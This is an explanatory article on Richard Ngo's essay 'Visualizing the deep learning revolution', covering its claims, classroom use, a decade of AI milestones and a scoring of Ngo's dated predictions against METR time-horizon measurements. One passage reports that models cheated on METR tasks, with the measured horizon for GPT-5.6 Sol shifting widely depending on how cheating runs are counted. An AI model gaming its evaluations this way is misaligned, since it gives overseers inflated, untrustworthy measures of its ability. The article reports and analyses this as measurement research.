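# Richard Ngo's "Visualizing the deep learning revolution" and how its extrapolation has held up

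## What the essay argues and how it has been used

*Visualizing the deep learning revolution* (2023) is an illustrated essay that the AI researcher Richard Ngo published on Medium. It covers roughly a decade of progress in deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots and image generators. Ngo argues that AI systems became vastly more capable, that this happened mainly because engineers scaled up simple methods, and that few experts predicted it. Several courses on AI safety and AI policy use the essay as an opening reading. The following account is based on published descriptions of the essay, namely an AI-generated abstract in an online catalogue, an entry in a casebook for law and policy students, and notes by people who read it for a course.

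### Richard Ngo

Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge, and worked as a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In a podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he recalled working there on early attempts to train AI from human feedback, using simulated robots that hopped or navigated mazes. He also recalled that DeepMind did little work on language at the time. Its leaders believed that an intelligent system needed experience of acting in an environment. Ngo had therefore worked inside a leading laboratory while it focused on a different approach from the one that became the main line of AI progress, models that learn mostly from text.

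After leaving DeepMind, Ngo spent a year on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge. In 2021 he joined OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. He was the in-house futurist on its governance team, forecasting what advanced AI would be able to do and what risks it would bring. He still held that job when he published the essay.

Ngo resigned from OpenAI on 13 November 2024, three weeks after his manager, Miles Brundage. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) had reported Brundage's exit on 24 October. Ngo told colleagues that events of the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long term, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. In a part of the message printed by Data Center Dynamics, he wrote that the "making AGI" part of OpenAI's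 mission seemed to him well on track, but that making it go well had proved much harder to help with. He now works independently on multi-agent intelligence, according to the profile *Richard Ngo* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Ngo also compiled the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, eight weeks of readings on how advanced AI might go wrong and what researchers could do about it. Groups of four to six people met weekly to discuss the readings, and participants didn't need a background in machine learning.

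### Some basic concepts

Deep learning has two components, a neural network and a procedure for optimising it. The network is called "deep" because it has many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Without that function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

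Training usually starts from random weights. The network makes a guess about some data, and a formula called the loss, L, measures how wrong the guess was. The optimisation procedure, gradient descent, then works out how L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. After many steps, the network can often do the task, although nobody has written down how to do it. The idea is old and was long out of fashion. According to the preface of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), most people still regarded neural networks as outdated only a few years before deep learning began to drive rapid progress in vision, speech and language.

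Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows with the size of the network and the amount of data, because an ordinary network uses every weight to process every example. Scaling means improving models by using more compute, data and parameters (the weights and other adjustable numbers) while keeping the basic method largely the same. Algorithmic progress means improving the method itself, so that the same performance takes less compute.

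A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, which lets researchers compare systems. In the ImageNet contest, for example, programs label photographs. The contest's "top-5 error" is the share of photographs whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. According to *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design* (2019), the winning error rate was above 25% in 2010 and 2011, when contestants still designed the visual features by hand. By 2013, when most teams used deep networks, it had fallen to 11.7%.

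Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. When the researcher Daniel Filan (2022) asked Ngo for a technical definition in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo said there wasn't one yet, but suggested some things "general" might mean. A general system could cope with a wide range of environments, learn a new task from a couple of demonstrations, or act coherently over weeks and months instead of hours. He thought these abilities were connected because each requires more than memorised rules of thumb, which can be enough in a narrow domain.

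### The three claims

Ngo cites evidence from vision, games, language and science that AI abilities have jumped. According to the catalogue abstract of Ngo's essay, vision models went from generating basic shapes to generating photorealistic images and video. Game-playing models went from simple Atari titles to strategy games that reward long-term planning. Language models learned to reason and write code, and in science AI systems made breakthroughs in predicting how proteins fold and proving mathematical theorems.

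A course participant's notes, *Week 1 AI and the Years Ahead*, name some of these advances. The games listed are Dota, a team-battle game; Minecraft; Go, where a program reached superhuman play by playing against itself; and Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, where play reached human level. The science examples are AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program; AlphaTensor, which found a faster way to multiply matrices; Minerva, a model for mathematics problems; and AlphaCode, which ranked in about the top 54% in programming competitions, a little below the middle of the field. The notes are undated, but they mention OpenAI's video generator Sora, which the public first saw in 2024. Either Ngo revised the essay or the participant added examples, so the list is at best a rough guide to the original.

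Ngo concludes from these cases that it has become hard to name a task beyond AI. This is weaker than saying that AI can do everything, and the participant's notes include an exception, which is that models could produce plans but had limited ability to carry them out. The claim also depends on which tasks people can name. A task that someone can specify precisely can usually be scored, and engineers can train models on tasks that can be scored. The participant recorded a related complaint that benchmarks were becoming less useful for tracking progress because they were soon solved. Work that takes weeks, or that has no agreed way of marking the answer, is harder to turn into a benchmark and even harder to show in a picture.

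Ngo attributes the jump to engineers running a few simple algorithms on vastly more compute, millions of times more than a decade earlier according to the catalogue abstract. He thinks a deeper theoretical understanding of deep learning contributed little. He had given Filan a longer version of this view a year before. He preferred to see neural networks as having gradually improved since before AI had a name, as people used more compute and made relatively few big changes to the algorithms. Many people instead describe a series of revolutions, from hand-written rules to statistics to deep learning. Ngo suggested that if no revolution was needed to get this far, perhaps AGI doesn't need one either. He also said that, over a period of decades, developers could plausibly use as much compute as one human brain, then as much as all living brains, then as much as the whole of human history. He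 argued that anyone who thinks neural networks would still fall well short at that point should give a specific reason.

Ngo's claim depends mainly on what "relatively few" means. In the notes, the participant attributes better image generation to bigger models and more data, but also to new methods: generative adversarial networks, transformers and diffusion models. Ngo's claim therefore has to be that scale accounts for most of the progress and new methods for the rest, and examples of impressive systems can't establish those proportions. He told Filan that he was very uncertain how much algorithmic progress further scaling would need.

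The point about theory also matters for safety. People usually know what each part of a system does when they design it piece by piece, but they may not when they get a better system by enlarging a network and training it for longer. In his curriculum, Ngo concluded that people might build AGI while knowing very little about how it thinks.

Ngo also claims that most experts failed to anticipate the pace of progress, and that those who did anticipate it often also warn that AGI could threaten human existence. The implied argument is that because these people were right about something most of their colleagues got wrong, their other, stranger-sounding belief deserves a hearing. The argument has some force, since the worry about AGI depends partly on how fast AI improves. But a person may be good at judging how quickly networks will improve and bad at judging what a very capable network would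 do, and the decade Ngo surveys tested only the first skill. And if people remember the successful forecasters mostly because they were already prominent for their warnings, the overlap between those who foresaw the progress and those who warn about AGI will look larger than it was.

### From the record to the future

All of these claims are about what had happened by 2023, so anyone can check them against the record. The essay also implies that progress would continue at about the same pace. The descriptions attach no firm date to this projection, though the participant's notes ask whether AGI might arrive within a decade, a question that may be the participant's own. Ngo gave dated predictions elsewhere. The editors of H2O's casebook *Case Studies in Public & Private Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* assign the projection as homework, asking students to extend the improvements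 by another few years and consider what AI systems will be capable of then.

To do that exercise properly, a student would need a quantity to extend, a reason to expect a curve of a certain shape, and grounds for thinking that whatever drove past progress will continue. The ImageNet figures show how much the forecast depends on the assumed shape. The winning error rate fell by more than 13 percentage points between 2011 and 2013. Another fall of the same size by 2015 would take it below zero, which is impossible. If it instead fell by the same proportion, which was more than half, it would reach between 5% and 6%, which is plausible.

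A series of pictures gives the student less than this to work with. Anyone who compares a smudgy generated face with a photorealistic one from several years later can see that the second is better, but not whether it is ten or a thousand times better, or what the next step of the same size would look like. Once the images pass for photographs, further improvement stops showing. Each picture is also a single output that somebody chose, so it doesn't show how many failures came before it. Pictures are better evidence than a table of error rates that AI changed enormously, but the vividness of the change is not a measure of its speed.

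A millionfold increase in compute over ten years is a growth rate of about fourfold a year, or a doubling every six months. Four more years at that rate would mean training runs about 250 times larger, and someone would have to find the chips, electricity and money for them. This projection covers only compute. Predicting what the systems will be able to do also requires assumptions about how much ability each increase in compute produces, and whether the abilities that improve are the ones that matter.

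Ngo had been cautious about this sort of reasoning in his conversation with Filan. He said that the Wright brothers thought powered flight was fifty years off about two years before they achieved it, and that Lord Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy close to the moment when it became feasible. But he found such examples a little cherry-picked. Fifty years ago, he said, people were wildly overconfident about how far rockets and nuclear power would get, because they saw a plausible path and missed the obstacles along it. The two kinds of example mostly cancelled out for him, leaving him uncertain. He largely deferred to a report by the analyst Ajeya Cotra for a date, and remembered her median estimate as around 2045 or 2050.

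### In the classroom

The essay was first used in the course that Ngo had designed. By 2023 the non-profit BlueDot Impact was running the course as *AI Alignment (2023)*, and the essay was first on the reading list for Unit 1, on artificial general intelligence. A facilitator's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* also includes it in that week's materials. In Ngo's earlier version of the curriculum, the week had opened with *Four Background Claims*, an essay by Nate Soares on why smarter-than-human AI would matter. Participants in 2023 therefore read about a decade of results before they read the argument for why those results were important.

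BlueDot kept the essay when it rewrote the alignment course, placing it in a new Unit 1, *AI and the years ahead*, after introductory videos on neural networks. It is also optional background reading in Unit 3 of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, a BlueDot-hosted course on how AI systems might cooperate with one another and with people. In BlueDot's course on the economics of transformative AI, the first unit includes it alongside readings that supplement its pictures with measurements, such as *RE-Bench*, which compares AI agents with human experts at AI research tasks.

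H2O, a platform for open teaching materials, first published the casebook in January 2024. It has the same title as *Case Studies in Public and Private Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a spring 2024 course that Harvard Law School offered jointly with the Kennedy School of Government. Ngo's essay is the first reading of the casebook's first week. The next day's readings include *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the AI pioneer Rich Sutton argues that general methods exploiting computation win out over methods that build in human knowledge. The editors ask students for counterexamples to Sutton's argument. They also assign part of a 2022 paper by Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who proposed a biologically inspired design for autonomous machines. Students therefore extrapolated from Ngo's examples and then read a rival account of what progress would require.

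In December 2024, a machine-learning researcher taking BlueDot's course wrote about its first week in *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course*. The researcher admitted to starting from "extreme ignorance" about AI safety, and took from Ngo's essay that scaling up compute had caused large jumps in AI. They considered the essay part of a gentle start to the week, and were more affected by the next reading, Adam Jones's piece on how much of a country's wages the companies that own AI systems might come to collect.

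## From 2012 to 2022: the decade of progress that the essay surveys

The decade Ngo surveys begins at about the time deep networks began to dominate the ImageNet contest. Over the next ten years, researchers used the same general kind of network to make pictures, play games, write text and predict the shapes of molecules. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, attributed the progress partly to hardware designed for machine learning and to open-source software. The systems below are landmarks of the period, though some may not appear in Ngo's essay.

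### Images and video

A network that labels photographs has a right answer to aim at. A network that makes photographs doesn't, because there are endless acceptable pictures of a face and no simple formula for how far a bad one is from being convincing. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, got around this by training a second network to do the measuring. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image x and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from G. The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

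min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E_x is an average over real images and E_z is an average over random inputs. Training adjusts D's weights to raise V, so that D gives real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. It adjusts G's weights to lower V, so that G produces images that D scores as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare G to counterfeiters and D to the police, with each side improving because the other does.

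They trained the two networks in turn, one step each. Early on, G's images are so poor that D rejects them with near certainty, which makes the second term almost flat and leaves G little slope to follow. They therefore trained G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same solution but a much steeper slope at the start. They also proved that, given unlimited capacity, the game has one solution, in which G reproduces the training data perfectly and D outputs ½ for every image. Real networks don't have this guarantee. If G trains too long without updates to D, it can start turning many different inputs into the same image.

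The first results were modest. Goodfellow and colleagues generated handwritten digits, small faces and small photographs, and claimed only that these could compete with images from the better existing models. They printed random samples rather than the best ones, and placed the nearest training images beside them so that readers could see the network hadn't memorised its data.

A different method, diffusion, produced the pictures that made image generators famous in 2022. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, replaced the one big leap from random numbers to image with a thousand small steps, each of which does have a right answer. They took a training image x₀ and mixed it with random noise ε:

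x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at step 1 to almost 0 at step 1,000, by which point the original picture survives at less than 1% of its strength. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and has to output the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the network's guess:

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of what the network identifies as noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats this for a set number of steps.

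On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the method scored 3.17 on FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better). The best adversarial network in the comparison that also worked without category labels scored 3.26. The method's development bears on Ngo's claim that theory contributed little. Ho and colleagues took the idea of diffusion from thermodynamics and derived their loss from probability theory, but the loss in its derived form gave an FID of 13.51. They reached 3.17 after experiments led them to drop the weighting that the derivation called for.

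Diffusion models that take a thousand passes through a network to make one image are slow compared with adversarial generators, which need only one. In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) got good samples in as few as 50 passes.

These models produced whatever resembled their training data, and nobody could ask them for anything in particular. To let text steer the image, engineers trained on pictures with captions. A language network turns the caption into a set of numbers, c, which the denoising network receives as an extra input. When generating, the program predicts the noise twice, once with the caption and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

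ε̂ = ε(x_t) + w · (ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t))

Setting w above 1 pushes each step towards whatever the caption adds, but makes the images less varied. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen used this technique in the spring of 2022. Stable Diffusion, which came out that August, could run on a good home computer because it removed noise from a compressed version of the image. That autumn, Meta's Make-A-Video and Google's Imagen Video extended diffusion to video by denoising a stack of frames together, which helps keep objects the same from one frame to the next. The clips were silent and lasted a few seconds.

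### Games

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a DeepMind agent that learned to play video games from the 1970s and 1980s using the pixels on the screen and changes in the score. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the total future score expected from taking action a in situation s and then playing as well as possible. If these estimates were perfect, the agent could play optimally by always picking the action with the highest value.

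Nobody can supply the correct values of Q, so the agent builds its own training target:

y = r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes points further in the future count for less. Gradient descent then reduces (y − Q(s, a))². The target y includes the network's own estimate, but it also includes r, which is an observed reward. Over many updates, the network's estimates come to reflect these rewards, first for the moves just before a score and then for the earlier moves that set it up.

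Earlier researchers had found that combining Q-learning with neural networks could make the estimates grow without limit. The DeepMind agent stored its last million frames and trained on random samples from them, so that a long run of near-identical screens wouldn't skew the weights. It also pressed random buttons to find out what they did, constantly at first and later a tenth of the time. The researchers used the same network and settings for all seven games, except that the agent chose an action every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the blinking lasers were invisible at the slower rate.

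The agent averaged 168 points at Breakout, where an expert human scored 31, and it also beat the human at Pong and Enduro. At Seaquest it scored only 1,705 to the human's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues wrote that it did poorly at some games because they require long-term strategy. By 2020, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), another system had succeeded at 57 Atari games.

The main difficulty in Dota 2, a game between two teams of five players, was planning far ahead. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a typical game involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in Go. Most of the map is also hidden from each team. Their system, OpenAI Five, learned by playing against itself for ten months. It used existing algorithms on a much larger scale, with a network 20 times the size of the one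 in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0.

OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That includes 3,140 games that human players abandoned, but the rate is still about 99% without them. The limits on the task matter more. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters, received the state of the game as tables of numbers instead of pixels, and followed hand-written rules when buying equipment. Even under these conditions, 29 teams beat it.

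StarCraft II, a war game with similar demands, gave a cleaner result later that year. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the full game under an anonymous account, with limits on its speed. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) reported that it was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Pure self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies in StarCraft, because strategy A can beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. AlphaStar therefore started by imitating human games, which alone put it above 84% of players, and then trained in a league that included opponents trained only to find its weaknesses.

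Diplomacy added negotiation among seven players, who bargain in private, then move at the same time, and are not bound by their promises. Self-play can in principle find an unbeatable strategy in a two-sided contest, but in a game that needs allies it may settle on habits that make no sense to people. In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented Meta's Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Cicero had separate parts for planning and conversation. The planner, which was penalised in training for straying too far from human play, predicted what each player would do, partly from the conversation so far, and chose Cicero's moves. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed nonsensical ones.

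Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people, who had not been told that one opponent was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the humans, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Experts judged 62% of unfiltered messages consistent with the state of the game when the language model worked alone, and 87% when it also had the board and the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues thought the league's five-minute limit on each round of negotiation had helped to hide the remaining mistakes.

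### Language

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. During training, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of ½ gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of 6.9. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Predicting text also incidentally teaches a model other skills. For example, learning some French lowers the loss on a web page that quotes a French sentence and then translates it.

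OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences where grammar alone can't settle it. The previous record was 63.7%. People score above 92%, and guessing between two candidates would give about 50%. GPT-2's writing contained errors such as fires burning under water. On familiar topics, roughly half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI acknowledged that it had hand-picked the samples it published.

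GPT-3, which followed in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) highlighted its ability to do a new task after seeing few or no examples, which GPT-2 mostly lacked. Until then, a strong result on a language task had usually required retraining a model on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a user could type a few worked examples into the prompt without changing the weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it on CoQA, in which a model answers conversational questions about a passage. GPT-3 scored 81.5 out of 100 with no examples and 85.0 with several, compared with 55 for GPT-2. It still did badly on some tests, including ANLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

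Part of the next improvement came from changing the prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps as well as the answers. *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that this draws out a model's ability to solve mathematical and common-sense problems. In 2022, the technique raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM from about 18% to about 57% on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The weights were the same both times, so the lower score had understated what the model could do.

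OpenAI released ChatGPT, a text predictor trained to answer questions, on 30 November 2022. OpenAI started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series and had people rank alternative replies. It then trained a second network to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot towards replies that this network scored highly. Ngo had worked on this general approach at DeepMind. OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and that this was hard to fix because there was no source of truth to check them against during reinforcement learning.

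### Science and mathematics

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Every two years, the CASP contest asks competitors to predict the structures of proteins from their amino acid sequences, using proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position.

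At CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest group. Scientists generally considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. Its median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. These results are stronger evidence of progress than most benchmark scores, because the organisers chose a problem that scientists already cared about and kept the answers secret. AlphaFold 2 predicted the final shape of a protein but did not show how it folds into that shape.

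In October 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers using 47 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's method of 1969 takes 49. AlphaTensor treated the search as a single-player game. Its method works in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, and anyone can check it by multiplying it out. Within days two mathematicians, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, had used AlphaTensor's results to find a better method for 5 × 5 tables than AlphaTensor had found.

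### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, thought the field was mistaking this sort of success for progress towards general intelligence. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), he argued that deep learning recognises patterns and works best when rough results are good enough. A phone can miss a few photographs of a rabbit without doing harm, but a car's mistakes can be dangerous, and Marcus described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. He also recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had urged hospitals in 2016 to stop training radiologists, and wrote that six years later deep learning had not replaced a single one.

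Marcus had similar complaints about language models. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which someone with a cold adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drank it and died. Marcus doubted that more scale would fix this, because the trends OpenAI had found were in predicting words, which he distinguished from comprehension. He also cited work at DeepMind and Google in which bigger models became more fluent but not correspondingly more truthful.

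Marcus's remedy was to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to variables, as algebra does. A rule such as x = y + 2 works for every y, including values no one has tried, whereas a network may fail on cases unlike its training data. His best evidence was a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one.

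By the end of 2022, the weakest part of this case was its claim about reasoning. PaLM had shown on word problems that a large network could work through several steps when prompted to, with no symbolic component added, though it still got more than two in five of the problems wrong. Despite their effect on the public, the new image generators did little to weaken the argument, because rough results are good enough for pictures.

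AlphaFold 2 and Cicero are harder to assign to a side. Marcus had already written in Nautilus that he counted AlphaFold 2 as a hybrid, because its designers built in ways of representing three-dimensional structure, and AlphaGo as another, because it searched through possible moves. Cicero and AlphaTensor fit the same description. The decade looks like one long success for deep learning if hybrids count as part of it, but if they count as Marcus's alternative, he can claim several of the best results. The evidence does favour him on one narrower point, since Cicero's language model made far fewer errors about the game when it received the board and a plan from outside the model.

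None of these systems refuted the complaint about reliability. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a review of ChatGPT at its launch, concluded that ChatGPT had not overcome the weaknesses of earlier language models. Strong results at Dota or StarCraft also did not show that a car would cope with an unusual road. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that his essay had been about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. The results of 2022 could not settle whether he or Ngo was right about that.

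## From 2023 to 2026: what happened next

The essay's projection has no dates, so no later event can strictly refute it. But in spring 2023 Ngo posted two Twitter threads with dated predictions, which he combined in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). That post is the closest thing to a dated version of the essay's projection. It contains a scale for measuring progress towards AGI, ten things he thought neural networks would do by the end of 2025, and four he thought the best humans would still do better.

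### A scale in human time

Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t per task. The time limit applies only to the experts. A 1-second AGI would beat people at recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-minute AGI would answer questions about a short passage, or blur part of an image in Photoshop. A 1-hour AGI would sit exams, write short articles and diagnose patients, and a 1-day AGI would develop new apps and review scientific papers. A 1-month AGI would, for example, found a startup or write an operating system. A 1-year AGI would beat humans at basically everything, because people can nearly always split longer projects into shorter parts.

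Ngo chose time as the measure because he thought staying coherent over long periods was very hard, even for people. The longer a language model works on a task, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Long tasks also take more compute and calendar time to practise, so developers can gather less data about them.

He judged that the systems of spring 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and "a couple of years" from being 1-hour AGIs. In the comments he offered a rough rule, a tenfold gain every 1.5 years:

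t = 1 second × 10^(years ÷ 1.5)

December 2026 is about 3.6 years later, so a tenfold gain every 1.5 years from a starting point of one second predicts an AGI of 10^2.4 seconds, or roughly 4 minutes, by now. Ngo added that someone could probably persuade him to double or halve the 1.5 years. Doubling it gives 16 seconds and halving it gives more than 17 hours, so the rule is very loose. It also conflicts with his "couple of years". Going from one second to one hour in two years requires a tenfold gain about every seven months, and going from one minute to one hour requires a tenfold gain about every 13 months. At the rate in the comments, the 1-hour AGI would arrive in 2028.

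### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has measured something similar. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs an AI agent on each task six times, then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

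p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is ½, so h is the time horizon.

On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. At the end of 2025, the longest reported horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. METR's latest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months or so.

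A 40-hour week is nearly 600 times as long as the four minutes that Ngo's rule predicts. But most of that gap was there from the start, since GPT-4 scores four minutes on METR's scale and Ngo put the systems of the time at one second. Going from four minutes to 40 hours in about three and a half years is a tenfold gain every 1.3 years, close to Ngo's guess of 1.5. The recent pace is faster, at about tenfold a year. One commenter on his post had expected such acceleration, reasoning that AI that could handle half-hour tasks would speed up AI research.

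The levels differ because Ngo set a much harder test. A t-AGI has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, whereas METR's horizon requires success only half the time, on tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's tasks are also self-contained, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. The people METR times are new to the task, so someone familiar with the project would often be faster. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

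Data from inside the AI companies suggest how much this matters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, Naam's extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Both estimates are far closer to Ngo's four minutes than to METR's week. They may be too pessimistic, though, because some of the jobs that staff hand to an AI may be impossible, and failing at those doesn't show how long a task it can manage. Naam lists this among the objections to the comparison. Anthropic has published less data of this kind and may be ahead.

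The week-long figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating by the models can change the estimate even more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

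Tenfold gains in task length also differ in difficulty, so a rule shouldn't treat them all as the same size. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth since GPT-4 was therefore relatively easy to achieve.

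### The predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo held each of his ten predictions with more than 50% confidence. He expected most of them to come true in about two years, but allowed 2.75 because other people would apply different standards. Some of the best evidence for grading them comes from Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026 she listed tasks that she was fairly sure AI could not yet do. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described AI agents writing a C compiler and porting a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. She scored her forecasts that August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

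Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises tests of judgement in METR's November update, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades other people's forecasts for 2025.

| Ngo's expectation | End of 2025 | December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has human-level awareness of its own situation | Cannot grade | Cannot grade | No human baseline for knowing that one is a neural network |
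| AI writes better real-world plans than any human | Cannot grade | Cannot grade | Needs a blind contest across many fields |
| AI does better than most peer reviewers | Doubtful | Doubtful | Models trailed people at scoring philosophical arguments: Newsroom America |
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps | Partly met | Mostly met | Strong on coding, less clear on unaided release: Cotra |
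| AI beats any human at any 10-minute office computer task | Probably not met | Probably not met | Company data on real work: Naam |
| AI writes award-winning stories and publishable books | Doubtful | Doubtful | Agents' writing still poor in August 2026: Planned Obsolescence |
| AI generates coherent 5-minute films | Not met | Close, but not shown | 4 minutes out of reach in January, near in August: Planned Obsolescence |
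| AI passes the Alignment Research Center's 2023 tests of autonomous replication | Cannot grade | Cannot grade | Time horizons come from different tasks: METR |
| 5% of US adults report repeated romantic or sexual interactions with a chat AI, and 1% a strong attachment | Cannot grade | Cannot grade | Needs a survey that asks about both |
| AIs cooperate without any multi-agent training | Cannot grade | Cannot grade | Needs full knowledge of how developers trained them |
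| Humans still better at novels | Probably right | Probably right | Same remark on writing: Planned Obsolescence |
| Humans still better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days | Right | Right, less clearly in software | Week-long tasks, but at even odds: Faisal |
| Humans still better at breakthroughs and new theorems | Right | Doubtful in mathematics | No Millennium Prize solution from OpenAI's o-series in 2025: *2025 in AI predictions*; open questions settled by AI in 2026: Planned Obsolescence |
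| Humans still better at manual labour | Right | Probably right | Few humanoid robots in production: Planned Obsolescence |

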